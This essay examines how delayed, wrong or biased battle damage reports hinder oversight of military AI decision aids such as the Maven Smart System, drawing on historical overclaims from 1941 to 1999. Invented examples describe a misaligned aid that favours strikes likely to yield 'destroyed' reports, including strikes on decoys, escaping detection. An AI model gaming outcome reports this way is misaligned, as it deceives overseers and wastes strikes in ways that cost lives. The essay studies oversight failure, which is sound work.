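# How late or missing results can hide a misaligned military decision aid

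## How strikes are recommended and how their results are judged

A military decision aid is software that recommends, ranks or assesses options for the person who makes the decision. Armed forces use such aids in targeting, which means deciding what to attack, which weapon to use, and whether to attack again. An aid's overseer is the person or body that must judge whether the aid is fit to use. The obvious way to judge it is to compare its advice with what happened. After a strike, that comparison depends on battle damage assessment (BDA), an estimate of what the strike did to the target. These estimates often arrive late or turn out wrong, and some strikes never get one. An aid whose advice serves the wrong end may therefore stay in use for some time before its results reveal the problem.

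### One strike, from detection to damage report

In an invented but ordinary case, a drone films a long truck parked beside a shed. A computer-vision model labels the truck a missile launcher on an analyst's screen, and the analyst accepts the label. Software ranks the aircraft within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. A specialist matches a bomb to the target, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and a commander approves the strike. The bomb falls, the drone films a flash and some smoke, and within minutes a first report records one launcher destroyed.

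Software shaped this decision twice before the bomb fell, in the label and in the ranking. It may also shape the record if it helps to interpret the pictures of the damage. The overseer now needs an outcome signal, which is any information about a decision's results that reaches the overseer. A good signal would show whether the truck was a launcher and whether the strike stopped it from launching. The first report is a poor substitute because it relies on the same video as the label. If the truck was a mobile crane, analysts who watch that video again will probably count it as a launcher again. This is a shared-source error, which the aid and its checker both make because they rely on the same evidence.

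Many strikes are planned in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the sequence, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. Weapons specialists and lawyers contribute, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircraft. American air planners traditionally allow 72 hours for the deliberate planning of a day's sorties, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*. The cycle ends with a damage report, which informs the choice between striking again and moving on. A false report that a launcher was destroyed therefore misleads the overseer and also takes a working launcher off the target list.

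### Three questions about damage

Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, an essay on the American strikes against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, reduces battle damage assessment (BDA) to three questions: what physical damage the strike did, whether it impaired the target's function, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. Official guidance adds practical questions, and the encyclopedia article *Battle damage assessment* lists among them whether the strike met the commander's objectives and whether to attack again. The method is in current use, and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches it in five training days.

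Physical damage is visible or measurable harm to an object or structure. Drone video may show it at once, and satellite images and pilots' reports provide more evidence over the following hours or days. For the truck by the shed, the evidence would be a burnt-out wreck.

Functional damage is the loss of the target's ability to do its job, and photographs seldom show whether it has occurred. A scorched launcher may still fire, and a command post with an intact roof may have nothing working inside. Analysts turn to intercepted communications, informants, and later images that show repairs or traffic. All of these take time, because analysts have nothing to observe until the target operates or noticeably fails to. Just Security notes that even confirming that a bomb hit the right building, or that an underground site survived, often takes weeks rather than hours.

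The effect on the wider system takes the longest to assess and is the hardest to trace to a particular recommendation. Analysts use launch counts, disrupted command networks and failing supply to judge whether the enemy is launching fewer missiles. A quiet week proves little, because the enemy may repair launchers, bring up spares, or hold missiles back for later. Even if launches fall, analysts cannot easily credit the drop to one strike out of hundreds. An overseer therefore struggles to judge a recommendation by the result closest to what commanders want.

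The answers to all three questions depend on ground truth, which is what happened as established by conclusive evidence, such as an on-site inspection. In enemy territory, inspectors may have to wait until the fighting ends, and they may never get in. This is one reason estimates of the damage in Iran have remained in dispute.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-known American aid of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to bring AI to military users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. It gathers intelligence from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) onto one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery. A user picks one, and an algorithm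 proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds in the same interface.

Defense One sums this up by saying that Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage. The two accounts differ slightly on the last step. Watching a feed after a strike is a job for a person, whereas assessing damage suggests that software does some of the estimating. Public descriptions leave it unclear how the work is divided. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, because if Maven's own detections feed the damage report, Maven is partly assessing the results of its own recommendations.

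Language models came later. According to CSIS, they let analysts question the system in ordinary language, and they can process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. A former Maven technology chief said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One describes a smaller role. It reports that Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used at the time, was an add-on that coordinated other modules and made no targeting recommendations itself, and that the parts of Maven that assess damage are older than any language model. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a model that only summarises and proposes next steps can still influence which targets a tired officer looks at first.

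Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) confirmed in October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. That list covers the whole department. The best evidence of which models Maven itself now uses is Michael's remark that its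 users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster.

Users can judge on the day whether they like a model and how fast it is, without knowing what any strike achieved. Maven has also since dropped the language model it used during the strikes of spring 2026, so any evidence those strikes might provide about a language model's part in Maven is about the old model.

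### The scale of its use

The United States began its campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system existed. By 28 March the count had passed 11,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports the White House's final figure as more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the targets had emerged during the fighting, without long planning, according to the news site LatestLY.

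These figures all count targets struck. They do not separate the targets Maven helped to find from the rest, or show how many of the struck targets stopped working.

The evidence for Maven's efficiency has the same limit. The most cited comparison, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat, is that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It measures throughput, and CSIS traces it to a series of exercises, whereas the 2,000 were working in a war. Sankar went further, saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, or a little over 14 seconds per strike.

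CSIS holds that faster targeting need not be less rigorous. Defense One disagrees, and argues from the strike on a girls' school in Minab that targets came faster than staff could validate them. One terrible case does not establish an error rate, but CSIS offers no error rate either. It seems clear that the aids have sped up the planning of strikes much more than the assessment of their results, because software can shorten planning from days to minutes but can't make an enemy reveal any sooner whether a bunker still works.

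Use of Maven is spreading regardless. Every American combatant command had Maven licences by early 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

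### A mistaken aid and a misaligned one

An aid can give bad advice because it is mistaken, meaning that it pursues its users' goal but gets something wrong, or because it is misaligned, meaning that its recommendations serve a different goal. Suppose commanders want fewer enemy missile launches and can strike either trucks in the open or the entrances of tunnels where crews keep most of the launchers. The figures below are invented.

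| | Truck in the open | Tunnel entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that one strike really prevents over the next month | 1 | 6 |
| Launches prevented, on the mistaken aid's estimate | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that the first damage report reads "destroyed" | 90% | 20% |

The mistaken aid ranks targets by the number of launches it expects a strike to prevent, which is what the commanders want. But its database lists the tunnels as abandoned, so it scores them at zero and puts the trucks first. The misaligned aid also puts the trucks first, because it in effect ranks targets by the chance that a report will read "destroyed". Developers could produce such a ranking unintentionally if they tuned an aid on damage reports because those were the data they had.

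Ten strikes recommended by either aid hit the same ten trucks and produce about nine reports of a destroyed target, so an overseer who compares the two records will find no difference. A sound aid would send the ten strikes to tunnel entrances and prevent 60 launches instead of 10, but it would look like the worst of the three on the early record because only about two of its ten first reports would read "destroyed".

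Launch counts will eventually show that the strikes on trucks have achieved little, but not whether the aid that recommended them is mistaken or misaligned. Correcting the database distinguishes the two. The mistaken aid's estimate for a tunnel entrance rises from zero to six, and the tunnels move to the top of its list. The misaligned aid's list stays the same, because the correction doesn't affect the chance of a report that reads "destroyed". An overseer who takes a misaligned aid for a mistaken one may therefore spend months supplying better facts without changing its recommendations.

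Nobody has proved that Maven or any other decision aid used in the Iran war was misaligned. The published criticism of Maven concerns old data and haste, which are sources of error rather than misalignment. The example shows only that nobody could have distinguished error from misalignment using a record of reported hits.

### Four faults in an outcome signal

An outcome signal can be late, wrong, missing, or available only for some kinds of cases. These faults need different remedies.

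Lag is the time between a decision and a trustworthy signal of its outcome. A late signal is still accurate, so the overseer can get it by waiting, but the strikes continue in the meantime. At 340 strikes a day and a three-week lag, forces will have carried out about 7,000 more strikes before the overseer learns what the first one did.

Waiting helps correct a wrong signal only if other evidence later contradicts it. Just Security recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders at first believed a missile strike had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, a senior figure in the regime, but he turned up alive in captivity months later. This was a human error and involved no misaligned AI, but it shows why a wrong signal can do more harm than none, since people have less reason to check again when a target is recorded as killed than when the result is missing.

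Sometimes no signal comes, for example because cloud covers the site or the drone leaves for its next task. If these gaps fall at random, the overseer's estimate of how often strikes succeed is less precise but not biased. If 60% of 1,000 strikes did what commanders intended, an overseer who learns the true results of 100 picked at random will usually estimate that share to within ten percentage points.

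Suppose half of those 1,000 strikes are against targets in the open, where 90% succeed, and half are against targets underground, where 30% do. The overall success rate is still 60%. If analysts check only the targets that a camera can see, they will find a rate of about 90%, even if every result they record is correct. Going from 100 such checks to 400 narrows the margin of error from about six points to three, but the estimate stays near 90%, which can make the wrong figure look more reliable. The aid's choice of targets can also cause this bias. If it favours trucks over tunnels, it also favours strikes whose results are easy to photograph, so its recommendations partly determine which outcomes the overseer sees.

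## Comparing reported hits with independent records

An overseer who receives a list of successful strikes needs to know who wrote it and whether anyone has evidence about the same strikes that did not come from the writer. Armed forces have often gone months or years without such evidence. In most of the cases below, someone eventually compared the reported results with an independent record and found an overclaim, a reported result larger than the real one, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Human error and faulty machines caused these overclaims. None of the cases involved a misaligned AI, so they are evidence only about how records of results go wrong.

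### The Butt Report, 1941

When the Second World War began, RAF Bomber Command had no way to check what its crews achieved. Its records of a raid relied on the crews' own accounts of where they had bombed and what they had seen. The Air Ministry wanted better evidence, and by 1941 ground staff were fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture automatically when the bombs dropped.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of these photographs, taken on night raids in June and July 1941, with the crews' claims. Only one in three of the aircraft that had reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the Ruhr, the industrial district that mattered most. On nights with a new moon, the share fell to one in fifteen.

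Butt's five-mile standard was generous. A circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles, so a crew could meet the standard and still hit only fields. The figures also exclude aircraft that set off but never reported an attack. Studies after the war supported Butt, finding that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

The comparison worked because the photographs did not depend on the crews' judgement and Butt did not work for Bomber Command. If the sample was fair, 633 photographs were enough to estimate the overall share to within about four percentage points. The breakdown by target is at least as useful as the average. A crew's report of an attack was probably right over a French port and almost certainly wrong over the Ruhr, yet the two reports looked the same in the record.

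Butt's findings began to circulate on 18 August 1941, about fifteen months after Britain began bombing Germany in earnest. Throughout those months, Bomber Command had kept sending crews to find particular targets in the dark. Senior RAF officers disputed Butt's statistics and commissioned their own study, which calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. That study extrapolated from the damage German bombs had done to British cities, so it had little bearing on whether British crews could find a German one. The photographs had shown that night attacks on particular targets were failing, but not what should replace them. In February 1942 the RAF turned to area bombing, which made whole cities the target.

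### Formosa, 1944

In October 1944 American carriers attacked Formosa, now Taiwan, and Japanese aircraft struck back at the ships for several days. Most of the reported successes came from the T Attack Force, a unit trained for darkness and storms, which sent out about thirty aircraft on each of three nights. Imperial General Headquarters announced that Japanese airmen had sunk twelve ships of cruiser size or larger and otherwise destroyed 23 more, according to an account by Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who had commanded the air fleet (U.S. Naval Institute, 1952). The Daily Wire gives the announced total as eleven carriers and two battleships sunk. A newspaper of the time, in *Great American Air Victories*, reported Japanese broadcasts that put the number sunk or damaged between 40 and 52. Such different totals suggest that nobody was keeping a single list of ships.

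Fukudome learned after the war that only two American cruisers had suffered serious damage. Both survived, and the Americans towed them to the repair base at Ulithi, according to Business Insider.

The overclaim built up in stages, without anyone needing to lie. Many of the airmen had never learned to recognise ships. Half of the T Attack Force came from the Army, and its crews had trained over the sea for between two and six months, although the Navy considered three years the minimum for night attacks. They took destroyers for cruisers and cruisers for battleships, and sometimes mistook the flash of an enemy gun for a hit. When several crews attacked the same ship, each reported it as a different one, and headquarters added the reports together. Officers questioned every crew on its return, but they could check what they heard only against more testimony.

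Fukudome distrusted the reports. From a statistical study of earlier claims, he estimated that the real result was about a third of the reported one, but it was less than a tenth. His estimate was too high because he assumed the unit was elite, and its crews were much less skilled than he believed. His doubts also had little chance to influence decisions, because the unit's commander radioed the claims to Tokyo and the Combined Fleet at the same time as to him.

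The fleet's commander, Admiral Toyoda, acted on the claims. Instead of holding his aircraft back for the coming defence of the Philippines, he ordered an all-out pursuit on 15 October of an American fleet that he believed was in ruins. The Americans were by then using their two damaged cruisers as bait. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail*, Vice Admiral Shima sailed out with two heavy cruisers and escorts, decided that the claims were wildly inflated, and went home. A strike of 107 aircraft went after the cruisers and suffered heavy losses. Fukudome put losses for the whole battle at 179 aircraft in attacks on ships and about 150 more over Formosa or on its airfields. A week later Japan could not provide air cover for its ships at Leyte Gulf.

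Reconnaissance crews reported on 16 October that the damage to the Americans was slight. This correction lagged by only a few days, but it came one day after Toyoda's order.

### Tanks and A-10 pilots, 1991

In Operation Desert Storm, an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for about six weeks before sending in ground troops. One rough goal was to destroy half of Iraq's ground equipment from the air, so the running count of wrecked tanks affected when the ground attack began. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* describes how a congressional committee later tested that count on three Republican Guard divisions. Central Command, the American headquarters, had estimated that aircraft destroyed 388 of their tanks. Analysts who studied U-2 spy plane photographs after the war found that figure too high by at least 100%, and perhaps by 134%,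 which puts the real number between 166 and 194.

Some of the excess came from pilots of the A-10, an attack aircraft that carried no gun camera. At the start of the war, Army intelligence officers accepted 75% of the kills that A-10 pilots claimed. CIA officials in Washington, who had satellite photographs, complained that the reports were wildly off, and by the end the official tally included only a third of the claims. This change alone would have cut the A-10's reported kills by more than half, even if the pilots had done equally well throughout.

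Fukudome had also chosen one third in 1944. Any fixed discount assumes that crews always exaggerate by about the same amount, but Butt's photographs had shown that the reliability of a claim varied more than sixfold from one target area to another. Officers can use a discount safely only if they keep testing it against an independent record under the conditions in which crews are currently flying.

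The satellite photographs could also lead to errors, because a modern guided weapon can destroy a tank and leave only a small entry hole. An analyst looking from above may count that tank as intact, so the CIA may have undercounted kills. The U-2 study still supports the CIA's conclusion that pilots tended to claim too many, though it doesn't confirm the exact size of the error.

The committee's study appeared in 1993, more than two years after the ground attack. Commanders had launched that attack believing that bombing had done about twice as much damage to these divisions as it really had. The mistake did little harm because the coalition was overwhelmingly stronger, but, as The Christian Science Monitor pointed out, it might hurt an army in a closer contest. Judging by later United Nations inspections described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bombing of Iraq's mobile Scud missiles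 also had less effect than people expected.

### The record of advanced weapons

The Gulf War made the reputation of several new weapons, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed the evidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the declassified version of a 1996 study, put the hit rate of the F-117 stealth aircraft at between 41% and 60%. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had all reported 80%. The Pentagon had also announced a 98% success rate for launches of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which GAO judged a poor guide to the missile's effectiveness, since a missile that launches successfully can still miss.

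Manufacturers had advertised laser-guided bombs as able to destroy one target with one bomb. GAO found that, on average, aircraft dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each target they destroyed.

GAO's account of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical sites shows a different kind of error. According to wartime assessments, bombing had destroyed 16 of 21 such sites, or 76%. United Nations inspectors later discovered that the list was incomplete. It had never included the depot at Khamisiyah, where they found evidence of chemical weapons. Even a perfect check of every strike would not have revealed the omission, because damage was assessed only at listed targets.

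The Air Force's supporters answered at once. *GAO Launches a Dud* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996) accused GAO of complaining repeatedly about faulty battle damage assessments and then basing its main conclusions on them. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, also objected that when several strikes fell between two damage assessments, GAO had divided the credit equally among them, although an early strike by a stealth aircraft against intact defences was worth more than a late one against a beaten enemy.

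These objections weaken GAO's comparisons between aircraft, which depend on knowing which strike destroyed which target. They do much less to defend the 80% hit rate, because if the records are too poor to support GAO's lower figure, they can't support the contractor's higher one either.

The Pentagon had meanwhile used the claims in its 1993 review of what forces and weapons to buy, which cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the war. GAO's classified study came out almost three years after that review and more than five years after the war.

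### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

The Army used the Patriot, an air-defence missile, to intercept the Scuds that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On 15 February 1991 President Bush told workers at the factory that made it that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* recalled. The official figure then fell repeatedly after the war, when there were no new interceptions to count. The table combines dates and rates from Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, from Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, and from Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*

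| Date | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 February 1991 | 98% (41 of 42) |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| December 1991 | over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

By April 1992 the Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed the warhead in only 25% of engagements, or about eleven of roughly 44. An engagement was one or more Patriots fired at one Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992, not the later air campaign report of the same title) examined the evidence for those eleven and found it strong for four, about 9% of all engagements. Strong evidence meant, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. The evidence for the rest (16% of engagements) was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

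The 9% is the share of engagements in which a Patriot kill was proven, though people often quote it as the Patriot's kill rate. The other 91% of engagements did not necessarily fail. Patriots may have destroyed some of those Scuds over the desert or the sea, where nobody recovered the pieces. GAO concluded that the data could prove neither success nor failure, so the true kill rate could be well above 9%. An overseer can still conclude from the low share of proven kills that most of the kills behind a claimed rate of 59% are unproven.

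Some of the weaker evidence for Patriot hits came from the battery's computer. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the system could not detect whether a Patriot had hit anything. It recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. The fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to do damage, and the computer would still record a probable kill. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets.

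The Army also treated the absence of damage on the ground as a sign of success. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress, explained why this was unreliable. Some units never looked for damage. The Army's ground survey relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached impact sites days or weeks late, often after people had filled in the craters. The survey covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, so the verification rate, the share of decisions whose results someone checks against ground truth, could be no higher than that.

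The absence of damage was also an unreliable sign of a Patriot success because, as the House committee noted, some Scuds broke up in flight or failed to explode when no Patriot had gone near them. To credit the Patriot with a dud warhead, the Army would have needed to know how many Scuds failed without being intercepted.

Israel checked more thoroughly, sending people to the impact sites after each attack. The Israeli journalist Reuven Pedatzur told the committee that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps partially damaging two more. Meanwhile, in Washington, the Patriot's reputation was helping to justify money for missile defence, according to Hildreth. GAO reported its finding in September 1992, 19 months after Bush's speech.

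### The dispute over the television footage

Television crews had filmed many of the interceptions, and George Lewis and the physicist Theodore Postol, colleagues at MIT, realised that the footage was an independent record. In their 1993 paper, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, they complained that the Army had ignored it.

A Patriot has to explode within five to ten metres of a Scud's warhead to have a good chance of destroying it, but a camera taking 30 frames a second records the Scud only about every 70 metres. Near misses couldn't be seen on such footage, so Lewis and Postol looked only for large ones. They called an attempt a clear miss if the Patriot's fireball appeared at least three times as far from the Scud as the Scud moved between frames. The explosion could have happened at any moment between two frames, so one of those three distances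 has to be subtracted, but the remaining 140 metres or so is still far beyond the Patriot's reach. By this rule, 24 of 32 attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud, and they used further signs, such as a flash when the object hit the ground, to judge whether the warhead had survived. They found no destroyed warhead in 27 to 29 engagements.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports that experts GAO consulted rejected the method. They objected that the cameras were too slow, that a single camera cannot show depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced the tapes. GAO did not do its own technical review of the tapes.

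Sullivan and five other physicists on an American Physical Society panel examined the method in detail. They agreed that the footage was imprecise but found that Lewis and Postol had allowed for this. They also showed that the two sets of scores could not both be right, because the Army's final figure implied 18 failures in all 44 engagements, while the videos appeared to show at least 26 in a sample of fewer than 30. However, the physicists did not re-measure the tapes, and one of them doubted whether the bright object in the pictures was always the warhead.

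Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), two of whom worked for Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, disagreed in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. They accepted eight of the 29 failures, in which a Scud did heavy damage on the ground. Another 17 were based on flashes, moving lights and similar signs, but they argued that a heavy object hitting the ground at great speed makes a flash whether or not it explodes. In the remaining four, the main evidence was a clear miss. For two of those, they wrote, the Army had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it.

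Their point about the flashes is serious, because twelve of the failures depended mainly on flashes. But rejecting that evidence only moves those engagements from "failed" to "unknown" and adds no proven kills. Raytheon's side accepts eight failures, and there is strong evidence for four kills. Nobody has established the results for the other 32 of the 44 Scuds to both sides' satisfaction, and the Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret.

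### The clock fault at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) fully explains this failure, tracing it to the way the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, so the computer, which could hold only 24 binary digits, used a shortened value. TEK Associates attributes the error in the calculated time,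 about one part in a million, to this shortened value.

The error was harmless at first, but it grew the longer the computer stayed on, and a Scud travels about two kilometres in a second.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

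After about 20 hours of operation, the radar's range gate had shifted so far that a Scud would be outside it. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar was searching the wrong area.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, Israel sent the Army data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous use. The system loses its target when the shift reaches 50%, which at that rate takes 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials confirmed the drift but never made this calculation, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how many hours that meant. Crews could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached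 Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Patriot's software had the right goal but miscalculated the time, so in the terms used earlier it was mistaken rather than misaligned. The fault still matters to anyone overseeing a decision aid, because a battery tested soon after a restart would have passed. A test done when a system enters service is unlikely to reveal an error that grows with use, unless it lasts as long as the real task.

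### Self-scoring, double counting and missing recordings

In the worst of these cases, the people who claimed the successes also judged them. Officials from the Patriot programme and related Army offices evaluated the missile with help from Raytheon, its manufacturer, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should never be its only judges, however honest they are, because they have too much at stake. They still wanted experts from both closely involved during the fighting, since nobody else could have corrected the Patriot's software so quickly. The overseer of a decision aid can likewise let the developer diagnose faults while someone else decides what counts as a success. But that decision is not independent if the damage report draws on the aid's own detections, as it may with Maven,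 even when an independent person signs the report.

Double counting is easier to catch. Davis testified that the Army's Patriot records included several instances in which operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Without inspecting the ground, an overseer can tell that such a total is impossible. Comparing claims with the number of targets that existed won't reveal every duplicate, but it takes little effort and an overseer can do it the same day. Software could make the same mistake by counting one truck twice if a drone and a satellite both saw it.

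Many of these arguments lasted for years because nobody had recorded what happened, and memory is a poor substitute for a record. Hildreth cited the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Officers remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship, but the ship's radar tapes showed it was climbing. The Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable ones were available, but American commanders left them off because they feared, reasonably in wartime, that the recorders would shut the system down during an attack. Israeli commanders used recorders on the batteries they controlled, and the Army first learned of the drifting range gate from Israeli data.

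## Finding what an enemy can fake or hide

An independent record can still mislead if the enemy has arranged what it shows. A commander who cannot stop an air campaign can build dummies for its cameras to record, hide real weapons, and clear away wreckage before anyone counts it. Real damage can also mislead, because the target may still work or may be out of use only until someone digs it out. The cases below run from 1991 to 2026, and none is proven to involve a misaligned AI.

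### Why hitting decoys can raise an aid's score

A decoy is a dummy that an enemy builds to resemble a valuable target, such as a launcher. The aid may recommend striking it because it looks like a launcher, and the analyst may then record a kill because its remains look like a wrecked one. Both mistakes come from the same resemblance, so the second judgement cannot correct the first. This is a shared-source error, like the crane in the drone video, except that here an enemy has planted the evidence.

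The figures in this example are invented. Suppose weapons hit 60% of the real vehicles that crews attack, and analysts always recognise those hits. Decoys stand still in the open, so weapons hit 95% of them, and analysts score 90% of those hits as kills. Two aids each recommend 100 strikes.

| | Aid that picks 10% decoys | Aid that picks 50% decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles attacked | 90 | 50 |
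| Real vehicles destroyed | 54 | 30 |
| Decoy hits scored as kills | about 9 | about 43 |
| Total kills reported | about 63 | about 73 |

The second aid destroys 24 fewer vehicles but has ten more reported kills. Each time an aid picks a decoy instead of a real vehicle, it destroys 0.6 fewer vehicles on average and adds about a quarter of a reported kill. Analysts mistake 90% of decoy hits for kills. If they mistook 63%, the two aids would have equal reported kills, and the better aid would have more only if the rate were lower still.

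An officer who distrusts both records and cuts their kill counts by the same fraction, as Fukudome did with the claims from Formosa, still ranks the worse aid first. Inspecting the wreckage from a small sample of kills works much better. Among 20 reported kills picked at random from each record, inspectors would expect to find about three decoys for the first aid and about twelve for the second.

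Better sensors may stop a mistaken aid from picking decoys, but they would not stop the misaligned aid described earlier, which ranks targets by the chance of a "destroyed" report. Here, a strike on a decoy produces that report about 86% of the time, compared with 60% for a strike on a real vehicle.

### The hunt for mobile Scuds, 1991

The Scuds that Patriot crews tried to intercept were launched from trucks that could drive away soon afterwards. Coalition leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab governments would then leave the alliance, so they diverted aircraft to hunt the trucks. The United States flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992).

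RAND's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001) describes Iraq's thorough preparations. Iraqi crews set out high-fidelity decoys, some of them East German, and hid the real launchers in gullies, in culverts and under highway bridges. They had also cut their setup and firing time to under half an hour, while Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes. The fixed launch sites that coalition aircraft bombed on the first night turned out to be decoys.

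Pilots circling over the desert later saw what they thought were mobile launchers 42 times, but they could aim well enough to release a weapon only eight times. A launcher looked almost the same as any other truck on their infrared and radar sensors.

Aircrews nevertheless reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers during the war. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American study of the air campaign, found that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats this finding. The crews' total was almost three times the 36 mobile launchers that planners believed Iraq owned, but that estimate later proved too low, so the comparison could not establish how many claims were false. Commanders publicly claimed only 16 mobile launchers and 30 fixed ones, according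 to Time.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) re-examined the available imagery and a small amount of gun-camera film, and found that many reported kills were vehicles that resembled launchers. A slow second look can evidently catch mistakes that a pilot makes in a few seconds, but it is less likely to catch a good decoy, because the decoy's makers expect people to study it. The agency also blamed Iraq's habit of keeping its launchers in areas full of similar vehicles, so some of the confusion arose without decoys.

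After the war, United Nations inspectors in Iraq found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. According to the fuller of two counts RAND gives, Iraq still had 19 of these launchers and 62 complete missiles.

The hunt may still have destroyed some launchers. The Defense Intelligence Agency pointed out that Iraq could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher, and senior American special forces officers claimed their teams had destroyed as many as a dozen. Iraq said it had lost none, but it might have said so either way. In June 1992, 16 months after the war, the Pentagon's spokesman admitted that there was still no accurate count. He wanted people to judge the hunt by whether Iraq had fired fewer missiles, which is a different measure and has its own problems.

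### Counting tanks in Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, after Serbian forces attacked the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The number of tanks destroyed by aircraft became a test of whether air power could defeat an army without troops on the ground, but the count kept changing. The figures below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), except General Clark's first estimate, which comes from Thomas (2000), *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority*. NATO's tank counts include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

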